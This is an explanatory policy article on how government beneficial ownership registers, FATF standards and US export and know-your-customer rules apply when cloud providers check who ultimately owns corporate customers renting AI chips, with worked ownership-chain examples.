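# Government beneficial ownership registers as a check on corporate cloud customers

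## What ownership registers are and why a cloud provider would consult one

A beneficial ownership register is a government database of the people who ultimately own or control companies. Governments built these registers because a company can hold a bank account, buy property and sign contracts while the person directing it stays hidden, which suits criminals, corrupt officials and people evading sanctions. A company can also rent computing power for a hidden owner in the same way.

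Suppose a three-week-old company called Alder Compute asks to rent four thousand AI chips from a cloud provider for three months. This kind of service, in which customers rent processors, storage and networks and use them remotely, is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider has Alder's name, billing address, payment card or bank account, and the internet addresses from which its staff log in. The provider can't tell from these details whose money it is or who will decide what the chips are used for.

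Other providers are in the same position. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists the data providers collect and how easily a customer could falsify it, based on conversations with providers and their privacy policies. Customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter the records of hardware and hours that providers keep for billing. They can potentially falsify much of the rest, including names, addresses, card details and device identifiers. So the provider will know almost exactly how much computing Alder uses, but will have to trust much of what Alder says about its identity.

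### Legal owners, beneficial owners and nominees

Alder's only shareholder is Birch Holdings, a company in another country. Birch's only shareholder on paper is Clara, who works for a firm that sets up and administers companies for clients. She put no money in and votes the shares as a man named Daniel tells her to. Daniel financed both companies and will choose what Alder runs.

A company's legal owner is the person or company named in its share records as the shareholder. Birch is Alder's legal owner, and Clara is Birch's. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the group, here Birch. The beneficial owner is the natural person (a human being) who ultimately owns or controls the company, regardless of who is named as shareholder. Daniel is the beneficial owner of both companies.

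Clara is a nominee, someone who holds shares or an office on behalf of another person, and Daniel, who instructs her, is the nominator. Companies can also be nominees. Nevis FSRC's *Revisions to Recommendation 24 Part 4 Nominee Arrangements* (2024), a notice from the financial regulator of a Caribbean island, describes two kinds of nominee: a shareholder who votes as the nominator instructs, and a director who routinely does a director's work under the nominator's instructions and is never the beneficial owner. Many countries allow these arrangements, so finding a nominee doesn't prove that a customer has done anything wrong, but it does mean the provider needs to check the nominator instead of the nominee named on the form.

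Alder itself may be a shell company, which has little or no business of its own and which somebody can use to hide who is acting. But many honest startups look much the same in their first month.

Real chains are messier than this one, and any definition of a beneficial owner needs a cut-off. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses the US Treasury's definition, which counts any individual who, directly or indirectly, exercises substantial control over a company or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. If Daniel held only 40 percent of Birch, and Birch only half of Alder, multiplying along the chain would give him 20 percent of Alder. He would then count only if he had substantial control. A company owned by five partners with 20 percent each would have no beneficial owner by shareholding. Such cases depend on the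 control test, which is much harder to apply from documents than a percentage threshold.

### What a register holds and who may look

Most countries have long kept an ordinary company register. It confirms that a company exists and lists its registered office, usually its directors, and in many countries its shareholders, who are its legal owners. A provider that looked up Alder this way might find Birch. If Birch's home country publishes shareholders, a second search would find Clara. Both records would be accurate, but neither would name Daniel.

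A beneficial ownership register is supposed to close that gap by making the company report the person at the end of the chain, typically with details such as date of birth, nationality and the kind of control that person has. But the information still comes from the company, so Daniel appears only if whoever files for Alder names him, or if somebody checks the filing and notices that he is missing.

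Governments give access to these registers under one of three models. Anyone can search a public register, such as the UK's. Under a restricted model, people outside government must first show a reason for searching, which EU law calls a legitimate interest. The EU moved to this model after its highest court ruled against general public access in 2022. Under an authorities-only model, access is limited to police, tax offices and similar bodies, and sometimes banks, which have a legal duty to check their customers. The US register, which the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 created, has never been open to the public.

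A register's access rules matter to a cloud provider about as much as its data. The provider can search a public register in minutes. To search a restricted one, it has to apply and give a justification, which an official may reject. It cannot use an authorities-only register unless the law gives cloud companies access.

### Recommendation 24

The push for registers owes much to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF sets standards, which its members write into their own legislation because FATF cannot make law, and it publishes lists of countries that fall badly short. Recommendation 24, which covers the ownership of companies and other legal persons, is one of the standards that FATF (2012) adopted in February 2012 and last amended in June 2026. Recommendation 25 covers trusts and similar arrangements.

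FATF revised Recommendation 24 in March 2022, after its country evaluations had found that governments were generally not effective at stopping the misuse of companies. According to FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R.24* (2022), countries must now make companies obtain and hold information on their own beneficial owners. A public authority, or a body working as a register, must also hold that information, unless the country has an alternative mechanism that gives authorities equally efficient access. The information must be adequate, accurate and up to date, and "accurate" means verified. The revision also tightened transparency requirements for nominees and requires countries to assess the risks of foreign companies with sufficient links to them, which could include a company like Birch.

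Thom Townsend, who directed the transparency group Open Ownership, judged that the changes "come close to mandating central beneficial ownership registers". In Open Ownership's *FATF recommendation 24*, he found it hard to see how any alternative could achieve what FATF wanted. Open Ownership campaigns for registers, so its view is unsurprising, but the 2022 text does put the burden on countries that want to do without one.

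FATF asks countries to combine the register with the company's own records and, where necessary, information held by banks, regulators and stock exchanges. According to FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023), countries that combined sources were more effective at preventing misuse than countries that relied on a single approach. An investigator can compare Alder's register entry with its bank file, but a cloud provider can't ask for that file. The access FATF required in 2022 is for competent authorities, and for public bodies when they buy goods and services, so a country can fully meet the standard without giving cloud companies access.

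### Why researchers proposed checking cloud customers

Customer verification, or know-your-customer (KYC), means establishing a customer's identity and checking that identity against evidence. Banks have done it for decades. The case for extending it to computing power grew out of US export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips remotely. When Egan and Heim wrote a year later, US cloud providers had no obligation to verify their customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI computing.

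Egan and Heim argued against an outright ban on such rentals. A provider can cut off rented access at any moment and already meters use by the hour, while a chip that has left the country can't be recalled. They thought the government could control cloud access more precisely than the chip trade, and could also learn early who was building the most capable AI models, at home and abroad. Both depend on the provider knowing who the customer is. Microsoft had already called for a scheme of this kind.

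Cost was the obvious objection. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent about $274 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime. To limit the cost, they suggested a high threshold, starting at roughly the computing power used to train models such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of projects would have qualified at the time. Orders of that size also tend to go through a sales team, because the customer needs thousands of chips in one connected cluster and has to ask in advance, so the provider has the time and opportunity to ask questions.

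Under the proposed checks, a cloud provider would collect a corporate customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, directors, senior managers and tax number. For every beneficial owner, it would collect a full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of a government identity document. It would then verify the answers, partly by checking domestic and foreign government registries. Warning signs would include an owner based in a country of concern, an unclear source of funding, and a request for far more computing power than the leading models of the day required.

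Egan and Heim expected most of this to be easy, since companies already have ownership details on hand for their banks. That is surely right for an honest customer, but Daniel can give the cloud provider the same documents he gave the bank, with Clara's name in them.

Egan and Heim recognized that shell companies were a problem. They had made enforcement difficult for the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that polices money laundering. A federal ownership register was due to open in January 2024, though the Treasury narrowed it in 2025. Egan and Heim thought the register could reduce the risk but that determined people would still hide, so they suggested that a government team carry out its own investigations and spot checks. There were few enough very large customers to make this realistic. They also worried that customers would split one big project into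 several small ones at different providers, and proposed that providers share information to catch them, if antitrust law allowed it. Ownership data would help here too, because if one person set up five companies and sent each to a different provider, that person's name might be the only thing the five accounts had in common.

*Governing Through the Cloud* took the idea further the next year. Heim and colleagues gave providers four jobs in the oversight of AI: securing their infrastructure, keeping records, verifying customers and what they run, and cutting off those who break the rules. They thought verifying the identity of large customers was likely feasible if the process was rigorous enough. For a well-resourced customer who is actively hiding, they thought it might take what banks call enhanced due diligence, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company or its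 beneficial owners. This suggests they did not expect routine checks, such as a database search, to be enough for such customers.

Two details in the paper matter for registers. It describes a beneficial owner as the "entity" that ultimately owns or controls the customer, which doesn't distinguish Daniel from Birch, although a provider may need to know about one and not the other. It also predicts that privacy law will cause less trouble because the customers are companies and European data protection law mainly protects individuals. That holds for Alder, but not once the provider asks for Daniel's home address and date of birth.

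Both papers proposed a dedicated unit in the US Commerce Department. Egan and Heim proposed that it draw on the expertise of FinCEN and of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that administers export controls. Both papers also proposed an international body modeled on FATF, since customers who dislike one country's checks can rent in another. Heim and colleagues doubted that states would cooperate as readily as they do against organized crime, because some might use lighter rules to attract cloud business, as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate taxes.

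### Four conditions for a useful register

Egan and Heim called it feasible to check customers against government registries. For the provider reviewing Alder's order, this is feasible only if the register meets four conditions.

1. It covers the customer. Some country with a register must require Alder to report its owners, and if Alder's filing stops at Birch, some country must require the same of Birch.
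2. The provider may query it. A complete and correct entry on Daniel is no help to a company that has no right to read it.
3. The entry is true. Alder must have named Daniel, and must update the filing if he sells. If it named Clara, the provider gets a false answer that looks official.
4. It answers the question that the provider has to answer. A check against a sanctions list may need a person's name, and Daniel's will do. Some export rules turn instead on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Then the provider needs to know about Birch, and a register that goes straight from Alder to Daniel may not mention Birch at all.

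## What US rules ask a provider to find out about a company's owners

US rules could require a cloud provider to apply three different ownership tests to one customer. A 2024 Commerce Department proposal would have the provider look for individuals who hold at least 25 percent of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. An export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. Another export rule, which the government has suspended until January 10, 2027, depends on whether blacklisted parties own half or more of the customer.

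The tests can give different results even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose a company in Singapore wants to rent AI chips. Ms A, who lives in Singapore, owns 40 percent of it, and a Cayman Islands holding company owns the other 60 percent. A company headquartered in Shenzhen, China, owns all of the holding company. Five people each own 20 percent of the Shenzhen company. There are no nominees, and the customer answers every question truthfully.

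### The 25 percent test

The 25 percent test comes from BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule for US companies that sell infrastructure as a service. Two presidential orders led to it. Executive Order 13984, of January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules making these companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, out of concern that hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, extended the planned rules to foreign resellers of cloud services and foreign customers who train large AI models. Both orders rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, so the proposal does not cover purely American customers.

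Order 13984 requires providers to verify "persons", which covers both individuals and entities. BIS therefore proposed that when a company opens an account, the provider should also identify the people behind it. It used Egan and Heim's definition of a beneficial owner, with a 25 percent ownership threshold and a substantial control test. BIS didn't define "substantial control" and asked the public what it should mean.

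Each provider would need a written customer identification program that sets out how it collects and checks this information. Before opening an account, it would have to establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. That term includes US citizens and permanent residents, companies formed under US law, and anyone located in the United States. If they are all US persons, the provider could stop there, but it could not rely on their word alone. It would have to continue its checks on a Delaware company with one foreign owner above 25 percent.

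For foreign customers and owners, the provider would collect a name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and the IP addresses they use the account from. A company would also state where it was formed and name its beneficial owners. The provider would then check the answers, using documents or other methods, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. BIS left the choice of method to the provider, which could search a government ownership register but wouldn't have to.

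The program would also have to cover failed checks, including when to refuse or close an account. Customers would have to report new beneficial owners, and providers would have to keep their customers' records for at least two years after an account was closed or last used. Providers would have to hold their foreign resellers to the same standard. A provider could escape most of these requirements by persuading the Commerce Secretary that it had a good enough program for detecting abuse of its services, and it might then never ask a customer about its owners.

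The required details are far fewer than those Egan and Heim proposed, and don't include a date of birth, nationality or identity document number. BIS left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them was unnecessary and unduly burdensome. But a provider that collected only the minimum would struggle to match a common name to a register entry. The required details also leave out the companies between a customer and its beneficial owners, so a provider could collect them all for the Singapore customer without learning that the Cayman company exists.

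BIS seems to have had simple cases in mind when it estimated the cost of these checks. It allowed about twenty minutes of a manager's time per new account, costing $39, to collect and verify the information. That may be enough for one person with a passport. For the Singapore customer, the provider would need share records from three jurisdictions to work out who holds 25 percent.

BIS had already asked for public views in September 2021, and received 21 comments. Commenters generally supported verifying customers' identities, but some predicted that it wouldn't work because malicious actors are savvy enough to avoid the checks. Others wanted to adjust the checks to the level of risk, which the 2024 proposal allows. Most expected substantial costs. Cloud companies didn't collect a standard set of information, although they normally required an email address and a payment method. BIS's summary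 of the comments covers verifying customers but not owners in particular. The objection about evasion seems stronger for owners, since a provider deals with its customer but may never have contact with the owner.

For the Singapore customer, Ms A counts as a beneficial owner because she holds 40 percent directly. BIS didn't explain how to count indirect stakes, but the usual method is to multiply along the chain. Each of the five shareholders in Shenzhen owns 20 percent of a company that indirectly owns 60 percent of the customer:

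0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12

Five other owners hold 12 percent each, so none of them reaches 25 percent. The customer can truthfully report Ms A as its only beneficial owner by shareholding, although the five together own more of the company than she does.

Substantial control might add another name. A 60 percent stake normally lets the Shenzhen company choose the customer's board, so there is a good case that whoever decides its votes has substantial control. That could be its chief executive, or one of the five shareholders if the others have agreed to vote as that person does. But any three of the five make a majority, and there may be no individual in charge. The customer could also name its own managing director in Singapore, who runs the business day to day. Since BIS left the term open, a provider would find it hard to show that this answer was wrong or incomplete.

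Even the most useful answer would only name a person. If the customer named a chief executive with an address in Shenzhen, the provider would have good reason to ask about a Chinese parent company, because the answer itself would not identify one.

The proposed rule imposes no duties until the agency issues a final version. Its comment period closed on April 29, 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Order 14110, which removed the basis for the proposed reports on AI training and for much of what the proposal required of resellers. He left in place Order 13984, which contains the basic instruction on verifying foreign customers and which he had signed on the last full day of his first term. The export rule of November 2026 amends a different set of regulations and does not put the customer identification program into force.

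### The headquarters test

For years, US export controls hardly applied to rented computing. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. These opinions left the gap that Egan and Heim wrote about.

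The controls on shipping chips had meanwhile become stricter. Since November 17, 2023, an exporter has needed a license to send advanced AI chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), such as China. This applies wherever the company itself is located, so shipping to a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore requires a license, just as shipping to its parent does. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that the requirement still applied. Companies had asked because the government had moved it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a wider set of chip controls, and then stopped enforcing that rule.

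BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the headquarters test to rented computing. BIS said in its press release that the rule aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

The new section of the export regulations, § 744.24, still controls chips. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company that meets the headquarters test. BIS decides on applications case by case. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use.

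#### Whose duty it is

The duty falls first on the company shipping the chips. But if a data center takes on a Chinese customer years after its chips arrived, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, has to get the license. In export law, a "transfer" can mean putting an item to a new use within the same foreign country, even if nothing moves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that this applies to whoever has the chips, including those who had no part in the original sale.

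BIS's summary refers to overseas data centers. A provider that buys chips in the United States and runs them there exports nothing, so the new requirement doesn't appear to reach it. The 2024 proposal would cover that provider but not its foreign subsidiaries. If a US cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary rented chips in Malaysia to the Singapore customer, the export rule would cover the subsidiary, but the proposal would not.

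#### The threshold

The license requirement applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). To calculate a chip's TPP, an exporter multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore about 15,800:

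990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

At 15,800 TPP per H100, it takes about 760 H100s to reach the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. If the four thousand chips Alder ordered were H100s, they would total about 63 million TPP, more than five times the threshold. Customers reach the threshold with fewer chips if the chips are newer and faster.

Splitting an order between buildings won't necessarily keep a customer below the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Whether a provider must add several customers together is unclear. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" that meets the headquarters test, while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If the threshold applies to customers' combined computing power, a provider would also need to know the parents of its small customers.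 Morrison Foerster advised the industry to consider commenting on both the threshold and how computing power is added up.

#### What counts as knowledge

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists, so a company can have it without being certain. BIS adopted the same definition for its 2024 proposal. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it knew or willfully avoided learning others. Under § 744.24, a company is judged by what it knew at the time of the transaction.

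A provider therefore takes a risk if it stops at the beneficial owner's name. If the Singapore customer reports that Ms A holds 40 percent, the obvious question is who holds the other 60. A provider that asked and received convincing false documents would be in a much better position than one that never asked.

#### Evidence of headquarters

BIS requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers. They must look for any ownership or control of the customer, direct or indirect, by people or companies in the listed countries. This requirement is broader than the headquarters test. It would cover the five Shenzhen shareholders' 12 percent stakes, which would not trigger a license requirement on their own but would give the provider a reason to look for a parent company.

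Neither BIS's summary of this duty nor its May 2026 guidance on chip shipments names a document or database that would prove where a parent has its headquarters. The guidance also doesn't define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent company". The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded from the guidance that exporters need procedures to identify a customer's parent, and where that parent has its headquarters, before they ship (*Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). A January 2026 rule already requires applicants for certain chip licenses to list remote users whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Russia or any of six other places (Federal Register, 2026).

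Companies often have their headquarters outside the country where they are incorporated, so a provider can't rely on a certificate of incorporation to determine where a customer is based. Tencent, for example, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Shenzhen.

The Singapore customer is easy to classify once the provider knows the whole ownership chain. The Cayman company owns most of the customer, the Shenzhen company owns the Cayman company, and the Shenzhen company has no corporate parent. The Shenzhen company is therefore the ultimate parent, and its headquarters are in China, so an overseas data center would need a license to rent the customer more than 12,000,000 TPP. The case would be harder if the Cayman company held 45 percent and Ms A held 55, because the May guidance gives no percentage at which a shareholder becomes a parent.

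#### Existing customers

Providers must also check their existing customers. If a data center was providing a significant volume of computing power to companies that meet the headquarters test before BIS published the rule, it must obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date may not be enough, because the wording requires the provider to have obtained the license. Morrison Foerster considered some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable. Many of these customers signed up when export law gave the provider little reason to ask about their parent companies.

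### The 50 percent test

BIS also restricts exports to named companies and people, through its Entity List and a separate list of military end users. It had long treated their subsidiaries as separate. According to Dorsey's *Commerce Extends US Export Control Restrictions* (2025), the restrictions did not apply to a company just because listed parties owned 50 percent or more of it. A listed company could therefore buy through a subsidiary that wasn't listed.

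On September 30, 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which one or more listed parties own at least 50 percent. The interim final rule, known as the Affiliates Rule, covers owners on BIS's two lists and, for some sanctions programs, on the Treasury's list of specially designated nationals, which includes individuals.

Searching for the customer's name on a list would no longer be enough. The law firm Paul, Weiss pointed out in *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* that the government's combined screening list doesn't include these unlisted subsidiaries. If a company knows that a foreign business partner has a listed owner, it must find out how much that owner holds or get a license. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* quotes BIS as calling this "an affirmative duty to determine the ownership." Large stakes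 below 50 percent don't trigger the restrictions, but BIS treats them as a warning sign, along with directors who sit on both companies' boards.

The rule took effect immediately but was in force for only about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Four days before the suspension was due to end, BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which postponed the rule's return to January 10, 2027. The rule will come back into force then unless BIS acts again. BIS has deferred the public comments on the rule to a later rulemaking, so it may still change the details.

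It is unclear how much the Affiliates Rule would matter for cloud rental. The rule applies to goods, software and technology under US export controls. Under the 2009 opinion, providing computing capacity is not an export of any of these, and Wiley thought the November 2026 rule narrowed that position but did not entirely overturn it. A provider would clearly need the 50 percent test when it sent controlled hardware or software to a customer, but might not need it for rental alone.

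If nobody in the Singapore customer's ownership chain is on a list, the Affiliates Rule doesn't affect it. If the Shenzhen company is on the Entity List, the rule would cover the customer, because the Shenzhen company owns 60 percent of it through a wholly owned subsidiary. If only Ms A is on a relevant list, her 40 percent would be only a warning sign.

The case is more complicated if three of the five Shenzhen shareholders are on a list. Together they own 60 percent of the Shenzhen company, which owns 60 percent of the customer through the Cayman company. The Treasury, which has long had its own 50 percent rule for sanctions, tests each company in the chain in turn. The three shareholders own more than half of the Shenzhen company, so the restrictions apply to it. They also apply to the Cayman company, which the Shenzhen company wholly owns, and to the customer, because the Cayman company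 owns more than half of it. Multiplying the two 60 percent stakes would instead give 36 percent, which is below the threshold. If BIS counts the same way as the Treasury, a provider would need to know the size of each stake at each level, including stakes too small for the 25 percent test.

### What a register of people can contribute

A beneficial ownership register with a 25 percent threshold fits the 2024 proposal well, since both cover the same individuals, but it is poorly suited to the headquarters test. An accurate entry for the Singapore customer could name only Ms A. A provider that relied on that entry alone would think the customer was a Singaporean business, and might rent several thousand chips to a Chinese group without a license.

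A register can also make a company appear to meet the headquarters test when it doesn't. Suppose a man living in Shenzhen personally owns all of a company whose headquarters and staff are in Singapore. The register would show an owner in China, and BIS's due diligence duty would require the provider to take notice. But the company doesn't meet the test, because it has no parent and its own headquarters is in Singapore.

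Lowering the register's threshold would help only partly. At 10 percent, the entry would have to include all five Shenzhen shareholders, and five owners with addresses in the same Chinese city would be a strong hint. But the entry still wouldn't identify the company through which they hold their shares. And if their combined stake were split equally among ten shareholders instead of five, each would hold 6 percent, and the entry wouldn't have to include any of them.

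An ordinary record of legal owners may be more useful for the headquarters test. It would show that the Cayman company holds 60 percent, so the provider would at least know which company to investigate next. How far the provider could trace ownership from there would depend on what records the Cayman Islands and China make available.

| Test | Status in December 2026 | Result for the Singapore customer | What a register of natural persons can show |
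|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals with at least 25 percent or substantial control | Commerce proposed it in January 2024; the November 2026 export rule did not adopt it | Ms A by shareholding; possibly someone else by control | The people this test is about, if the entry is true and uses a similar definition |
| Headquarters of the customer or its ultimate parent | In force since November 19, 2026 for rented computing above 12,000,000 TPP | Meets the test, because the ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen | At most a clue, such as an owner's address; not the parent company or its headquarters |
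| Listed parties with 50 percent or more | BIS has suspended it until January 10, 2027 | Covered if the Shenzhen company is on the Entity List | A listed individual with a large enough stake; not a listed company in the chain |

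## What the US federal register collected and what remains of it

The US beneficial ownership register opened on January 1, 2024, under the Corporate Transparency Act, which required about 32 million companies to report their owners. Since March 2025, only about 20,000 companies, all formed abroad, have had to report, and FinCEN has announced that it will delete what American companies already filed. Cloud providers could never search the register, but government investigators could use it, for example in the spot checks that Egan and Heim proposed.

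### Who had to report, and what

Congress enacted the CTA on January 1, 2021, over President Trump's veto, and FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) set out the detailed duties. A company had to report if somebody had created it by filing a document with a US state or an Indian tribe, usually at the secretary of state's office, which keeps the state's company records. A company formed abroad had to report if it had registered to do business in a state. Sole traders and most ordinary partnerships didn't have to report, because nobody files anything to create them.

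A company first checked whether one of the Act's exemptions applied. If none did, it identified its beneficial owners using the same 25 percent and substantial control tests as the BIS proposal for cloud customers. Unlike BIS, FinCEN defined substantial control, and its definition covers senior officers such as the chief executive, anyone who can appoint or remove those officers or most of the board, and anyone with substantial influence over important decisions. Nearly every company has someone in charge and so had at least one person to name, even if no shareholder held 25 percent.

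The Act also excludes people who act as nominees for somebody else. If Alder had been an American company, it would have had to name Daniel, and naming Clara in his place would have broken the law.

Each company reported its legal name, any trade names, its US address, its place of formation and its tax number. For each beneficial owner, it reported a full name, date of birth, home address, and the number and an image of a passport, driver's license or similar document. Companies formed from 2024 onward also had to name their "company applicants", the people who filed the formation papers or directed the filing. These were often lawyers or employees of firms that set up companies. A person who expected to appear in many reports could give FinCEN these details once and receive a FinCEN identifier, a number that companies could report instead.

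This is close to what Egan and Heim wanted cloud providers to collect, and far more than the minimum in the BIS proposal. But reports left out an owner's nationality, the size of the stake and the companies through which the owner held it, so they were little help in applying the 50 percent test or finding an ultimate parent. Under a small exception, if a person held a stake only through companies that were exempt from reporting, the report could name those companies instead. PPC Land's *FinCEN drops US ownership filings cutting 9bn a year in compliance costs* notes that the current rule still allows this kind of substitution in specific circumstances.

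Companies that existed before 2024 had a year to file, those formed during 2024 had 90 days, and later ones had 30. After filing, a company had 30 days to report any change in its ownership information, according to ABA Banking Journal. Willful violations could bring fines of up to $500 a day and up to two years in prison.

A company that met every deadline could still be missing from the register or have an out-of-date entry. Alder was three weeks old and might lawfully not have filed yet. If Daniel had later sold his stake, the register could have kept listing him as the owner for another month.

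### Why many large cloud customers never appeared

The proposed version of the rule, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2021), describes 23 exemptions that Congress wrote into the Act. Most are for businesses that already answer to a regulator or publish information about themselves, such as banks, insurers, public utilities and companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Treasury Secretary could add exemptions with the agreement of the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, but FinCEN didn't propose any in 2021.

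The exemption that matters most for cloud providers is the one for large operating companies. A company qualified if it met all of these conditions:

- it had more than 20 full-time employees in the United States;
- its federal tax return for the previous year showed more than $5 million in US sales;
- it had a physical office in the United States.

Congress was targeting shell companies, which rarely have staff, sales or an office, so it made sense to exempt businesses that have all three. But a company that could pay $50 million out of its sales for a training run on the scale of GPT-4 would be well above the $5 million sales threshold, and would almost certainly have more than the 20 employees specified. A separate exemption covered subsidiaries that certain exempt companies wholly owned or controlled, so a large American company could set up a new subsidiary just to rent chips, and neither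 would have to report.

The exemption for large operating companies applied regardless of who owned them. Under the original rule, for example, a Chinese group's California subsidiary with 50 engineers and $10 million in US sales could lawfully stay out of the register in 2024.

Young AI companies were the main group of big customers that still had to report, because the condition counts sales, not money from investors. A start-up could raise $500 million, spend most of it on computing and still have to report if it had sold little. The original register would have been most useful for checking customers like this and small new companies with no staff, including the shell companies that worried Egan and Heim.

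### The court challenges

Opponents challenged the Act's constitutionality before most companies had filed. In March 2024, a federal judge in Alabama ruled in National Small Business United that Congress had exceeded its powers. The judge blocked enforcement only against the plaintiffs, who included a small-business association and its members, so other companies still had to report.

The Eleventh Circuit appeals court reversed that decision on December 16, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025) quotes the court's finding that the Act "facially regulates economic activity", which puts it within Congress's power over interstate commerce. The court also held that the Act does not, on its face, violate the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. That holding concerns the Act in general, so a particular company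 could still argue that the Act was unconstitutional in its own case. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, published after the August 2026 rule, reports that a petition for Supreme Court review was still pending.

Two Texas cases caused more disruption because the judges' orders applied nationwide. On December 3, 2024, four weeks before the main filing deadline, the judge in Texas Top Cop Shop temporarily barred the government from enforcing the Act. The Supreme Court put that order on hold on January 23, 2025. Business Law Today's *The Corporate Transparency Act Is Still on Pause, but Less So* explains that the order therefore no longer blocked enforcement while the litigation continued. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the Act was constitutional.

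Companies still didn't have to file, because the judge in the other case, Smith, had issued a similar order on January 7. He put that order on hold on February 18, and FinCEN then gave most companies until March 21, 2025. The judge never ruled on the merits of the new deadline or the Act. In March 2026, according to Law360's *Smith et al v. United States Department of The Treasury et al*, he declined to restart the case. The government had argued that new Treasury rules would leave the plaintiffs with nothing to sue over.

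By then the Treasury had narrowed the register. On March 2, 2025, less than three weeks before the new deadline, it announced that it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or American companies.

### The 2025 and 2026 rules

On March 26, 2025, FinCEN removed American companies from the definition of a reporting company through an interim final rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), which took effect immediately. FinCEN used its power to add exemptions, which it had not used in 2021, after the Treasury Secretary determined that these companies' reports "would not serve the public interest" and would not be "highly useful" to national security and law enforcement agencies.

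FinCEN also exempted US persons who own foreign companies. A foreign company that has registered in a US state must still report, but it leaves out its American owners. If all its owners are American, it files a report about itself and names no owners. Foreign companies that were already registered had until April 25, 2025, to file, and those that register now have 30 days.

FinCEN's final rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026, Federal Register document 2026-16576), took effect on August 14, 2026. It made both exemptions permanent and added two smaller ones. Foreign companies no longer have to name American company applicants, and Americans with a FinCEN identifier no longer have to keep their details up to date.

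The final rule added little to the interim rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the final rule in *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026). It reported FinCEN's estimate that the final rule would save only about $233,000 more than the interim rule in its first year. GAO also found that FinCEN should have waited 60 days before the final rule took effect, as the law requires for major rules, and that the exception FinCEN relied on did not apply. The early start probably made little difference to American companies, since the interim rule already exempted them.

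Three lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown, Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, put the number of companies covered at about 32 million before the change and about 20,000 after it. The share that no longer has to report is therefore:

1 − (20,000 ÷ 32,000,000) ≈ 99.94 percent

This matches the figure of "over 99.9%" in a lawsuit against the rules, which The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026) summarizes. In the lawsuit, this is a share of the companies that originally had to report. In some press releases it becomes 99.9 percent of all businesses, which is a different claim because the original 32 million did not include businesses that were exempt from the start, such as large operating companies.

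### Whether FinCEN has deleted the data

In September 2025, the small-business lobby group NFIB published *Major Win for Main Street* (2025), celebrating FinCEN's promise to destroy American owners' data. FinCEN announced in August 2026 how it would do so. According to Bisanz and colleagues, it expects to sweep the database once, removing information about American companies and about any individual it reasonably believes to be a US person, for example because the record includes a US passport or driver's license. It won't delete anything that companies file after February 10, 2027, 180 days after the rule's publication.

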